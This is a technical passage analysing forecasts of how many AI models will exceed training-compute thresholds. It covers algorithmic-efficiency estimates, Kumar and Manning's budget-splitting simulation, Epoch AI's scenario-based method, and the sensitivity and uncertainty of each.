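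On the logarithmic scale, the error in the threshold is t times the error in log10 g. A 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.3 for g corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.36 after three years. That is about as large as the error in a single compute estimate based on benchmark scores. But the same threshold applies to every model released that year, so they all share this error.

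The effect on a count depends on how many models lie just below the threshold. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's counts rose by a factor of 3.7 for each tenfold reduction in the threshold. If model sizes are still spread that way, lowering the threshold by a factor of 27 multiplies the number of qualifying releases in the third year by 6.4. For g between 1.8 and 5.3, the multiplier ranges from 2.7 to 17. Widening the range for g to between 1 and 50 would give multipliers from 1 to several hundred, but the upper end would require extrapolating far beyond the model sizes the counts cover.

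### Why efficiency is hard to separate from compute

Newer models generally have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression can explain their performance by either. Only models that lie off the compute trend help to separate the two. In the invented dataset of 30 models, compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year with a scatter of 0.40. Release date accounts for 89% of the variance in log compute, which makes the standard error of the effect of compute three times as large as it would be if compute varied as much but independently of date.

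The *Rosetta Stone* paper shows with real data how much this matters. Ho and colleagues also estimated k from all models with known compute, instead of from the Llama families, and g fell to 2.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5). When they fitted compute and date in one regression, g rose to 20 (7 to 40). Both fits use the same capability scores, yet neither fit's interval contains the other fit's central estimate.

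Another problem, which more data wouldn't solve, is that the equation from 2024 assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms also scale up more, the regression attributes some of the algorithmic gain to scale, and the estimated efficiency trend is too slow. If they scale up less because they can lead without it, the estimated trend is too fast.

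Whitfill simulated this with the actual dataset sizes and dates, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between algorithmic quality and dataset size reduced the estimate to 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

Whitfill also compared the regression's estimate of the data exponent β, about 0.04, with the estimate of about 0.37 from controlled experiments, which avoid the problem by holding the algorithms fixed. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, it may be nine times too high. That factor applies to the logarithm of g, so 3 times a year would become 3^(1/9), or 1.13 times a year. Whitfill calls the ninefold factor a first-pass figure, since the two studies differ in many other ways. It seems better to treat it as a sign of how large the bias could be than to apply it as a correction.

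### Combining the two trends

A forecast of the frontier's effective compute adds the two trends on the logarithmic scale. If compute grows by c orders of magnitude a year, efficiency grows by a = log10 g, and the largest run starts at C₀, then

log10 E(t) = log10 C₀ + t(c + a),

and the variance is

σ₀² + t²(σ_c² + σ_a² + 2ρσ_cσ_a).

Here E(t) is effective compute, σ₀ is the error in the starting level, assumed independent of the two rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in c and a. Epoch's 90% interval for compute growth, 4 to 6 times a year, gives σ_c = 0.054. With σ_a = 0.12 and no error in the starting level, the results after three years are:

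| Correlation ρ | 90% range for effective compute |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | Factor of 3.3 either way |
| 0 | Factor of 4.4 either way |
| 0.5 | Factor of 5.7 either way |

The estimation method tends to make ρ negative, because efficiency is whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. If capability scores at the frontier rise by r a year, the *Rosetta Stone* equation implies

ln g = r/k − (yearly growth in ln C).

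The paper puts r at 0.55, so r/k is about 3.3, and effective compute grows by a factor of about 26 a year. If compute accounts for a factor of 4.6, efficiency accounts for the remaining 5.7, close to the published 6. If compute really grew by a factor of 3.4, the same scores would imply an efficiency gain of 7.8. Because the product stays at 26, overestimating one trend means underestimating the other. If this is the only link between the errors, ρ equals −σ_c/σ_a, or about −0.45 with the figures above.

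Future changes in the two trends, by contrast, are probably positively correlated. A developer with more money can buy more chips and hire more researchers, and Epoch AI notes that algorithmic progress and hardware investment seem to have grown together. If a shortage of capital slows compute growth, it may slow efficiency gains too.

A simulation can include both effects. In each repetition, the analyst resamples the models once, fits both trends to that sample and keeps the two rates as a pair. If the repetition includes a later slowdown in compute, the analyst also draws how much efficiency slows. Drawing each rate from its own published interval assumes, without justification, that ρ is zero.

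### Gains that depend on scale

The formula T₀/g^t applies one rate to models of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, those innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. The total gain was still below 100-fold after adding published estimates for the innovations they didn't test, whereas the estimate from 2024 implies a gain of about 22,000-fold.

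Most of the gap could come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, and got a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

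The measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage widens with size, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a similar problem with image classifiers. The compute required to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, but the compute required to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months.

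When efficiency gains depend on scale, the efficiency trend also depends on future compute growth. In the comparison with LSTMs, efficiency rose 63% a year while compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, so the advantage rose roughly with compute to the power 0.35. If compute grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year, the same relationship would give efficiency gains of 37% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only while A is below T, so if compute stops growing, progress eventually stops too.

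That paper presents Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against a single efficiency multiplier as conclusive, which seems too strong. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated over five orders of magnitude, and that their experiments don't cover post-training or better data. It also notes that capabilities improved in the most recent year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

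The main risk to a count comes from small models. After three years at g = 3, a threshold that began at 10^25 FLOP has fallen to 3.7×10^23, and a model trained with that much compute may not get the full gain that researchers measured on larger ones. T(t) would then fall more slowly than the formula implies, and the analyst would count too many small models. Distillation has the opposite effect. Epoch's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger, but it does give analysts reason to distrust a single g far from the model sizes used to estimate it.

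### When compute estimates already assume an efficiency

Some of the compute figures in an efficiency regression may themselves come from benchmark scores. The method that Epoch AI uses for these estimates overstates the compute of models with better algorithms than those behind its curve. In an idealised case, the estimate is

log10 Ĉ = log10 C + a·t,

where t is the time since the curve's models came out. The estimate is really the model's effective compute, with the curve's date as the reference date.

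An analyst who fits an efficiency trend to such estimates will find no progress since the curve was made, whatever the true rate, and will attribute the missing progress to growth in compute. If compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, the fit gives annual growth factors of 13.8 for compute and 1 for efficiency. Real datasets mix both kinds of estimate, so the bias is smaller. But the models without disclosed compute are often recent frontier models, and points at the end of the period have the most influence on a slope.

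Leaving these records out of the efficiency fit solves the problem. The fit then relies mostly on models from more open developers, whose efficiency may differ, so the analyst should say which models it includes.

For a count based on capability, however, benchmark-based estimates can be useful without adjustment. If the curve's date is the reference date, the analyst can compare the estimates directly with T₀. Multiplying them by g^t would count the same efficiency gain twice.

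### Why Epoch AI left efficiency out of its count

Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast has no input for algorithmic progress. It counts models above fixed amounts of compute, so efficiency could change the result only by changing how much developers invest or how many models they train. Epoch AI found little evidence on how large that effect is, and even its direction is unclear. If capabilities level off at some amount of effective compute, better algorithms bring that point closer, and investment would presumably slow afterwards. If capabilities don't level off, better algorithms make the next generation of models more valuable and may speed up investment. Epoch AI says its conservative and aggressive scenarios partly cover these two cases, though without explicitly linking them to algorithms.

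Leaving efficiency out is the right choice for a legal threshold, because an input with an uncertain size and an unknown sign would have made the model more complicated without making it more accurate. Epoch AI did include efficiency when a forecast needed it, in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which concerns the compute needed for transformative AI. That model's distribution for efficiency growth is centred on 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775), or 2.5 times a year (1.8 to 6.0). Because the figure comes from computer vision, the model also has an uncertain multiplier for how well the rate carries over to other fields.

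Because the forecast omits an efficiency trend, it doesn't estimate how many models below a threshold will match the capability the threshold once stood for. Using Epoch's projected yearly releases at the falling threshold T(t) to estimate that number would rely on the part of the projection that covers real models least well. With 2023 as the reference year, T(t) falls to 3.7×10^23 FLOP in 2026. That is about three orders of magnitude below the largest known run, and the Notable Models dataset leaves out many models at that scale. Counting models by capability would need a broader dataset as well as an efficiency trend.

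## Forecasting counts by dividing a total compute budget among models

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed fixed amounts of compute, so they need no efficiency trend. To turn a year's training compute into a list of models, they treat the industry's total as a single budget, decide how much the largest run takes, and divide the rest among smaller models until it runs out.

### The simulation in six steps

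1. Project the total compute available for AI. The median growth rate is 4.1 times a year, an average of 3.4 and 6.3 with three times as much weight on the lower rate. The simulation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.
2. Set aside part of the total for training models that developers will release: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Draw the largest run's share of that training compute from a lognormal distribution based on a range of 5% to 50%.
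4. Divide the training compute among size classes, using a gradient k drawn from 0.9 to 1.1.
5. Fill each class with models, one at a time, until its budget is spent.
6. Count the models above each threshold, repeat everything 1,000 times, and read off the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

The gradient k controls how much compute goes to small models. Models smaller than a fraction x of the largest run together receive a share x^k of the training compute. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope k. With k = 1, models less than a tenth the size of the largest run get a tenth of the compute. With k = 0.9 they get 12.6%, and with k = 1.1 they get 7.9%.

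A thousand repetitions are enough for this purpose. The upper end of the range for 10^25 FLOP in 2028 is 306 models, with a sampling error of about 8, which is small compared with the width of the range.

### One size class by hand

The dataset's models from 2023 used 1.35×10^26 FLOP in total. The largest, Gemini Ultra, used 5×10^25. Models within one order of magnitude of it used 1.22×10^26, or 90% of the total, which is the share expected when k = 1.

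To fill this class, the simulation needs a size for each model between 5×10^24 and 5×10^25 FLOP. If it draws sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model uses

(5×10^25 − 5×10^24) / ln 10 ≈ 1.95×10^25 FLOP,

and the budget pays for 1.22×10^26 / 1.95×10^25 ≈ 6.2 models. The last model drawn will usually exceed the remaining budget. Keeping it gives an average of about 6.9 models, and discarding it gives 5.9. This sounds trivial, but by 2028 the simulation has filled about ten such classes above 10^25 FLOP, so the choice changes the final count by about ten.

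The dataset has 11 models in this class, almost twice the calculated number. Gemini Ultra used 5×10^25 of the class's compute, and the other ten models used an average of 7.2×10^24 each. Developers trained more models near the bottom of the class than an even spread on a logarithmic scale would produce.

### A formula for the median count

When k = 1, the simulation's average result has a simple formula. Let C be a year's training compute, s the largest run's share and L = s × C the size of the largest run. The compute is then spread evenly over model sizes up to L. Dividing the compute at each size by the size itself gives the number of models, and adding these up from the threshold T to L gives

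N = (1/s) × ln(L/T)

new models above the threshold that year. If L is below T, there are none. For other values of k the formula becomes

N = (1/s) × k/(k − 1) × (1 − (T/L)^(k−1)).

The table uses the first version with median inputs. The calculation starts from the 2023 training total and assumes that training took 40% of all compute that year too. It sets s at 15.8%, the geometric midpoint of 5% and 50%, and adds the new models to the 24 that were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024.

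| End of | Largest run that year (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.6×10^26 | 47 | 8 | 0 |
| 2026 | 1.5×10^27 | 78 | 25 | 2 |
| 2027 | 4.5×10^27 | 117 | 49 | 12 |
| 2028 | 1.9×10^28 | 164 | 82 | 30 |

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 117 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2027 and 165 at the end of 2028. For 10^26 FLOP, their median is 47 at the end of 2027, with a 90% range of 27 to 81 that rises to 45 to 148 a year later. The formula's results are close enough to these to use it for checking which inputs most affect the count, though it leaves out the randomness and the rounding to whole models.

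It also explains why each year brings more new models above a fixed threshold than the last, a finding Kumar and Manning emphasise. When the largest run grows by a factor of 4.1 and its share stays the same, the yearly count rises by (1/s) × ln 4.1, or about 9 models. Yearly additions above 10^25 FLOP therefore go from 23 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. The cumulative count grows faster than a straight line but much more slowly than training compute, which increases 52-fold over the same three years even after accounting for the fall in training's share.

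### What makes the range wide

Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty. The figures below are for models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028, with the other inputs held at their medians.

| Input | Values compared | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 3.3 and 4.9 times a year | 145 and 181 |
| Training's share of all compute in 2027 and 2028 | 20% and 40% | 159 and 168 |
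| Gradient k | 1.1 and 0.9 | 141 and 197 |
| Largest run's share of training compute | 50% and 5% | 78 and 376 |

The forecast count depends far more on the largest run's share of the budget, s, than on anything else. Doubling the total budget without changing the share makes every model twice as large and adds only ln 2/s, or about 4, models a year. Halving the share roughly doubles the number of models the same budget can support.

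The relative effects of the growth rate and the largest run's share change at higher thresholds. At 10^27 FLOP, growth of 3.3 times a year gives 15 models by the end of 2028, and growth of 4.9 times gives 44. Varying the largest run's share gives a similar range, from 17 models at 50% to 43 at 5%. A larger share still means fewer models, but it makes the biggest ones larger, so the first model passes 10^27 FLOP in 2025 with a share of 50% and in 2027 with a share of 5%.

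#### One draw or a new draw each year

The width of the range also depends on how often the simulation draws its random inputs. If it draws one growth rate and uses it every year, errors accumulate, and by 2028 total compute is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 at 90% coverage. If it draws a new rate each year, fast and slow years partly cancel, and the factor falls to 1.6. The difference is modest for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ranges from 145 to 181 with a single draw and from about 156 to 173 with yearly draws.

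The same choice matters much more for the largest run's share. If 5% and 50% are the ends of a 90% interval, drawing one share and keeping it for every year gives the range of 78 to 376 in the table. Drawing a new share each year narrows the range to roughly 115 to 285 and raises the median to about 180. Kumar and Manning's published range of 103 to 306 is between these two in width.

Drawing the share separately each year accounts for changes in the industry, since one company may train an unusually large model one year and nobody may do so the next. But if the analyst is wrong about how concentrated training is, the error lasts for the whole forecast, which is a reason to draw the share only once. A simulation can include both kinds of uncertainty by drawing a long-run average share once and adding separate variation each year.

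### Two growth rates averaged into one

With noise of standard deviation 0.5 around 4.1, 90% of growth rates fall between 3.3 and 4.9. The historical rate that Kumar and Manning used as an input, 6.3, is 4.4 standard deviations above the centre. A thousand runs would almost never include a rate that high, even though the historical rate has a quarter of the weight in the average.

Drawing a rate of 3.4 in three quarters of the runs and 6.3 in the rest would keep the same average but give a standard deviation of 1.26, before adding any noise. By the end of 2028, the lower rate gives 148 models at 10^25 FLOP and the higher rate gives 203. At 10^27 FLOP, they give 17 and 63. Using only the average hides this disagreement, which matters much more for a rule set at 10^27 FLOP than for the EU's threshold of 10^25.

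#### What the lower rate measures

The lower rate comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. Dean projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25 times a year to the end of 2027, because chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories produce 1.65 times as much. He expects the leading AI company's share of that stock to grow about 1.5 times a year, so its computing power would grow about 3.4 times a year.

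The 3.4 is therefore a forecast for one company, but Kumar and Manning apply it to all AI compute. Replacing it with Dean's global rate would lower the weighted average from 4.1 to about 3.3 and the median count of models above 10^25 FLOP from 164 to 144. Using 2.25 alone would lower the count to 111. Kumar and Manning also extend their forecast a year beyond Dean's, and Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year after 2027.

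There is still a reasonable case for using the company's rate, because the models above 10^25 FLOP come mostly from a few companies, and much of the world's AI compute is used for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. But if the budget covers only those few companies, the largest run must take a bigger share of it, which lowers the count.

Evidence since April 2025 suggests that growth of 4.1 times a year is about right for a leading developer but too high for the world. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the global stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge of 2023, when the computing power of newly sold chips grew at about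 the historical rate of 6.3 times a year. If the computing power of newly sold chips keeps growing at its more recent rate of 2.5 times a year, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to that rate.

If growth is 3 times a year throughout, the formula gives 137 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That is well inside the published range, so changing the growth rate shifts the median but does little to discredit the forecast.

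### How much compute goes to training

Kumar and Manning's training shares also follow Dean's forecast for a leading company. Dean estimates that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024 and expects about the same in 2025 and 2026. He projects a decline in 2027, from 30% in the first quarter to 20% in the last, as the company shifts compute to research experiments. Kumar and Manning keep the share at 30% for 2027 and 2028.

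Dean calls this part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast", and the decline depends on AI systems taking over much of AI research in 2027. The count is not very sensitive to the decline. Reducing the share to 20% in the last two years removes about 5 models above 10^25 FLOP. An error in the 40% doesn't affect the formula's result if it is the same factor in every year, including 2023, because the projection starts from recorded training compute and uses only the change in the share.

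The definition of training compute has a somewhat larger effect. Dean allocates another 20% of the leading company's compute to generating synthetic data, separately from its training runs. The European Commission's rule generally counts this compute if developers keep the data private. Adding all of it would raise a training budget from 40% to 60% and increase the 2028 count by about 10 models.

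### How concentrated training is

The most important input, the largest run's share of training compute, has the least data behind it. Gemini Ultra used 37% of the dataset's total in 2023. If total training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 in 2024, GPT-4o, that year's largest model, used about 7%. These two shares span most of the range from 5% to 50%, so a wide distribution seems right. If every year from 2025 to 2028 looked like 2023, the formula would give 93 models above 10^25 FLOP, fewer than the published lower end of 103.

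Kumar and Manning's median of about 16% is plausible given a rough independent check against data on who has the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If all organisations spent the same fraction of their compute on training, and OpenAI put its whole training budget into one run, that run would take 10% to 15% of total training compute. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply between them, so the run would take more than 20% to 30% of those five developers' training compute. Dividing OpenAI's budget among several models would lower all of these figures.

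The share may not stay there, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies double their share of the world's compute in 2.5 years. If the largest run's share of training compute rose at that pace from 15.8% in 2025, it would reach 36% in 2028. The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP would then stay between 23 and 25 a year, and the total at the end of 2028 would be 119 instead of 164.

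The prediction that each year will bring more new models than the last therefore depends on training not becoming more concentrated. A simulation that draws every year's share from the same distribution allows for random variation between years, but not for a steady trend. An analyst could add a trend by letting the median share rise or fall at an uncertain rate.

### Errors in the compute estimates

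In their main text, Kumar and Manning describe random draws for growth, the largest run's share and k, but not for the compute of individual models. Uncertainty in those compute estimates therefore appears to affect the forecasts only through the historical data.

Those errors affect the training total from which the projection starts. If a shared assumption makes that total too high or too low by a factor of 2, the count above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 moves by about 17 models. The count of models already above the threshold is also uncertain, although the simulation takes it as given.

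Errors in compute estimates matter most for the largest run's share, which a single estimate can change substantially. If Gemini Ultra had used 2.5×10^25 FLOP, half of the published figure, its share of the 2023 total would have been 23% instead of 37%. The range of 5% to 50% is wide enough to cover an error like that, but only if the analyst chose it with such errors in mind. Redrawing every model's compute from its uncertainty distribution before calculating each past year's share would show how much of the apparent variation between years is measurement error.

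The published range also depends on the rule for dividing the budget. Epoch AI projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one, while Kumar and Manning's range is 27 to 81. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable because Epoch's lower scenario isn't a 5th percentile.

### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A rule could instead cover every model trained with compute within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

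This is because setting T = L/10 in the formula reduces the count to ln 10/s, which doesn't depend on total compute. Faster growth raises the threshold and the models' compute together. With a share s of 15.8%, the count is 14.6 models. The gradient k also has little effect, since values of 0.9 and 1.1 give 14.7 and 14.3 models.

The forecast for any one year is still uncertain, even though the median is stable. The count is 46 with a share of 5% and 4.6 with a share of 50%, so using a relative threshold doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from concentration. But this uncertainty stays the same however long the forecast is, whereas with a fixed threshold it widens over time if growth is uncertain.

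Fixed and relative thresholds also cover different models. In 2023, a relative threshold would have been 5×10^24 FLOP and would have covered 11 models, while only 4 models were above the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year. On the median path for 2028, the relative threshold would be 1.9×10^27 FLOP and would cover about 15 of the 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP that year.

A relative threshold makes the rule depend heavily on the estimate for a single model. If analysts overestimate the largest run by a factor of 2, the threshold doubles too, and the rule leaves out about 4 (ln 2/s) of the 15 models it should cover. A regulator could also miss an unannounced run and set the threshold too low. Developers can calculate their own compute before training starts, but they can't know how large a competitor's next model will be.

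## Forecasting counts by sampling models below the largest run

Kumar and Manning start from the industry's total compute and work out how many models it is enough to train. Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast instead starts from the number of models and derives total compute. For each future year, the simulation projects the size of the largest run, sets how many notable models developers will release, and draws those models' sizes from the historical spread below the largest run. The number of draws above a threshold is that year's count of new models over it, and adding up the years gives the cumulative count.

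### The size of the largest run

The largest run's compute L depends on what a developer spends on hardware:

L = (investment ÷ price per chip) × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × duration.

Investment is the up-front cost of the whole cluster, including servers, switches and cables, so the price per chip includes a share of those costs.

| Input | Starting value | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | About $3 billion at the start of 2025 | Set by the scenario |
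| Price per H100 chip | $24,000 to $48,000 | 1.0 to 1.2 times |
| Peak speed | 9.9×10^14 to 1.98×10^15 FLOP/s | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Utilisation | 20% to 60% | None given |
| Duration | 100 days | 1.0 to 1.31 times at first, levelling off at about nine months |

The speed range runs from the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers to its speed with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI dates the chip to July 2023, ten months after it became available, because models trained on a new chip have typically appeared about that long after its release.

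At the log-scale midpoints of these ranges, $3 billion buys about 88,000 chips, which perform 3.7×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Assuming hardware got better and cheaper for 18 months after July 2023 raises this to 5.5×10^26. The estimate of Grok-3's training compute, 4.6×10^26 FLOP, is between these figures. This is only a weak check, because $3 billion is roughly the cost of clusters like the one that trained Grok-3.

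If the starting ranges for price, speed and utilisation are independent 80% intervals, together they make L uncertain by a factor of 2.1 either way. Errors in the growth rates accumulate, so by 2030 the factor is about 3.2, and the top of the range is about ten times the bottom.

#### Hardware price-performance

Price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar buys, grows by a factor of 1.3 a year in the median case. A later Epoch AI analysis of chip sales found faster growth from 2023 to 2025, by a factor of 1.49 a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 1.36 to 1.66). Over five years, the difference would make the largest run about twice as large for the same spending.

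The newer figure averages over all AI chips sold and leaves out servers, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate therefore relies heavily on one change of chip generation.

An analyst who adopts the faster rate should also reconsider the growth in investment. Epoch AI didn't fit its historical investment trend of about 3 times a year to spending data. It divided the growth in training compute by the growth in price-performance and duration:

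4.6 / (1.3 × 1.13) ≈ 3.1.

If price-performance rose to 1.49 and investment stayed the same, compute would grow by a factor of 5.3 a year, faster than the trend from which the 3.1 came. The errors in price-performance and investment are negatively correlated, like those in compute growth and algorithmic efficiency.

The median scenario's published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Growth from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to the scenario's $200 billion by 2030 is only 2.3 times a year, which makes compute grow about 3.4 times a year instead of 4.6. At the slower rate, the largest run still reaches about 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030.

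### Drawing the other models

Epoch AI estimates the spread of model sizes by fitting a log-linear trend to the compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and making a histogram of the residuals. It then shifts and scales the histogram so that the largest run equals 1. Each model's size is now a fraction of the largest run, so the same histogram can be used for 2012 or 2029. A few models are close to the largest run in size, and many more are much smaller.

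The simulation then moves models between sizes in the histogram so that a chosen number are larger than a tenth of the largest run. This doesn't change the total or the largest run.

If M is the year's total number of models and S(x) is the share of them larger than a fraction x of the largest run, the expected number of new models above a threshold T is

M × S(T/L).

The number of models near the largest run fixes one point on the curve. In the median scenario for 2030, 11 of the 162 models are above a tenth of the largest run, so S(0.1) is 6.8%. Elsewhere in its report, Epoch gives 140 models for the same year, which matches 18% annual growth from its 2025 figure of 61.

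The random draws themselves add little uncertainty. If 85 models each have a 60% chance of exceeding the threshold, the expected count is 51 and its standard deviation is √(85 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.5 models.

### What the bands cover and what the scenarios cover

Epoch AI draws price-performance, duration and the distribution of compute at random, and their uncertainty produces the 80% bands on its graphs. For investment, the total number of models and the number near the top, it uses three fixed paths each, one per scenario, rather than a probability distribution.

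| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released, 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Count above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Count above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First models above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

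In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters they are already building, but disappointing progress discourages them from building much larger ones. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers train models near the frontier.

The three paths for the total number of models extrapolate the same history in different ways. The median path continues the average growth of 18% a year since 2010. The conservative path adds three or four models a year, because a straight line fits the data from 2010 to 2024 better than an exponential does. On the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, the straight line scores 59 and the exponential 71. If the data start in 2000, the exponential fits better, with a score of 112 against 124 for the straight line. The aggressive path assumes that the slight decline in the number of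 models since 2021 is entirely due to late reporting, and continues the earlier growth of 25% a year.

Each 80% band therefore assumes a particular scenario. The band around 235 shows how much hardware, duration and the spread of sizes could change the count if investment and the number of models follow their median paths exactly. It leaves out uncertainty about those two paths, so a reader who treats it as the total uncertainty will be far too confident.

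### Turning scenarios into a probability interval

Epoch AI doesn't state a probability that the true count falls between 61 and 528. It calls the outer scenarios plausible extremes. The conservative scenario combines low investment with high concentration because that gives the lowest count, and Epoch AI says this combination isn't necessarily likely.

Setting all the inputs to their extremes at once can produce a wider range than intended. Suppose the conservative and aggressive values of each input are its 10th and 90th percentiles, and the three inputs have equal, additive effects on the logarithm of the count. If the inputs always move together, the range from 61 to 528 is an 80% interval. If they are independent, that range covers about 97% of outcomes, and the 80% interval is only 108 to 375.

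The true correlation is hard to judge. A boom in investment would probably bring more models, but it could also make the largest runs so expensive that fewer developers can stay within a factor of ten of them.

A simulation would draw all three inputs from distributions, with an explicit correlation, instead of fixing them. Some evidence for choosing those distributions comes from March 2025, when 13 Epoch AI staff members gave medians and 10th and 90th percentiles for investment in 2028 and for the number of models near the top in 2027. The scenario paths roughly match the average forecasts. These forecasts cover only two of the inputs, for one year each, and come from people who work with the same data.

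Weighting the scenarios is simpler. Suppose errors are lognormal and the 80% band around each scenario's 2030 count is a factor of 1.5 either way.

| Weights on conservative, median and aggressive | 90% range for the count above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 61 to 540 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 47 to 690 |

If each outer scenario gets a tenth of the weight, the 5th and 95th percentiles nearly match the two scenarios' central counts, so a reader who treats 61 to 528 as a 90% interval is implicitly using weights close to these. If each gets a quarter, the 5th percentile falls below the lower central count and the 95th falls above the higher one. The weights are a judgement in either case, but others can dispute them once an analyst has written them down.

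### Which inputs matter, and when

For its sensitivity analysis, Epoch AI moved one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value, held the others constant, and measured the relative change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

The number of models near the largest run in compute strongly affects the forecast count at first, but has little effect by 2030. In early 2025, the 10^26 FLOP threshold was about a fifth of the largest run, so only models near that run could exceed it. On the median path, the threshold is about one two-thousandth of the largest run by 2030. Moving a few models from just below a tenth of the largest run to just above it then doesn't change the count, because they exceed the threshold either way.

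The total number of models, M, becomes more important over time. The projected count is proportional to M, whose values for 2030 range from 68 to 310, a factor of 4.6. The shape of the distribution matters throughout. Replacing the 2010 distribution with the 2017 one, which has a very different shape, can change the projected count by up to a factor of 2.

Investment has a smaller effect, even though its range is by far the widest. Epoch AI puts that range at a factor of about 300 in 2030, although the $30 billion and $1 trillion in its scenarios differ by only a factor of 33. More investment raises L, which changes where the analyst evaluates S, but it doesn't add models. Once most models are above the threshold, making them all larger has little effect on the count.

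Hardware and duration matter least. Their uncertainty spans a factor of 3 to 10, and it also affects the counts only through L. The 80% bands account for uncertainty in both, but not in the total number of models.

These results are for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^28 FLOP will still be fairly close to the largest run in 2030 under the conservative scenario, so investment and the number of models near the top should matter for longer.

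### Checking the scenarios against the power supply

The method doesn't start from a budget, so the sampled models can use more compute than the world can supply. In the median scenario, all the models together use about five times as much compute as the largest run.

Epoch AI checked this by adding up each year's projected compute, calculating how many of the best available chips it would take to perform it in a year, and multiplying by the power each chip needs. Its first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed too much power in 2030. It therefore cut the median scenario's investment in the largest run, about $300 billion, by a third, and the aggressive scenario's, about $2 trillion, by half.

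After the change, training in the median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half of the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch expected AI data centres to have worldwide. The aggressive scenario still needs 700 gigawatts, which matches the highest demand estimate in a report by the research organisation RAND, and nearly all of that power would have to go to training. Epoch calls this plausible but unlikely, which is another reason not to read 528 as an ordinary upper percentile.

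The cut in investment probably had little effect on the count above 10^26 FLOP, because reducing L by a third lowers every model's compute by only 0.18 orders of magnitude, and by 2030 most models exceed the threshold by much more than that. Power shortages limit the size of the largest models more than the number of models above a low threshold.

A probabilistic version could draw a limit on power supply in each repetition and shrink the largest runs when their total power demand exceeds it. Discarding those repetitions instead would remove many futures with large numbers of models, lowering the count for a reason unrelated to how many models developers will train.

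### Models that the dataset leaves out

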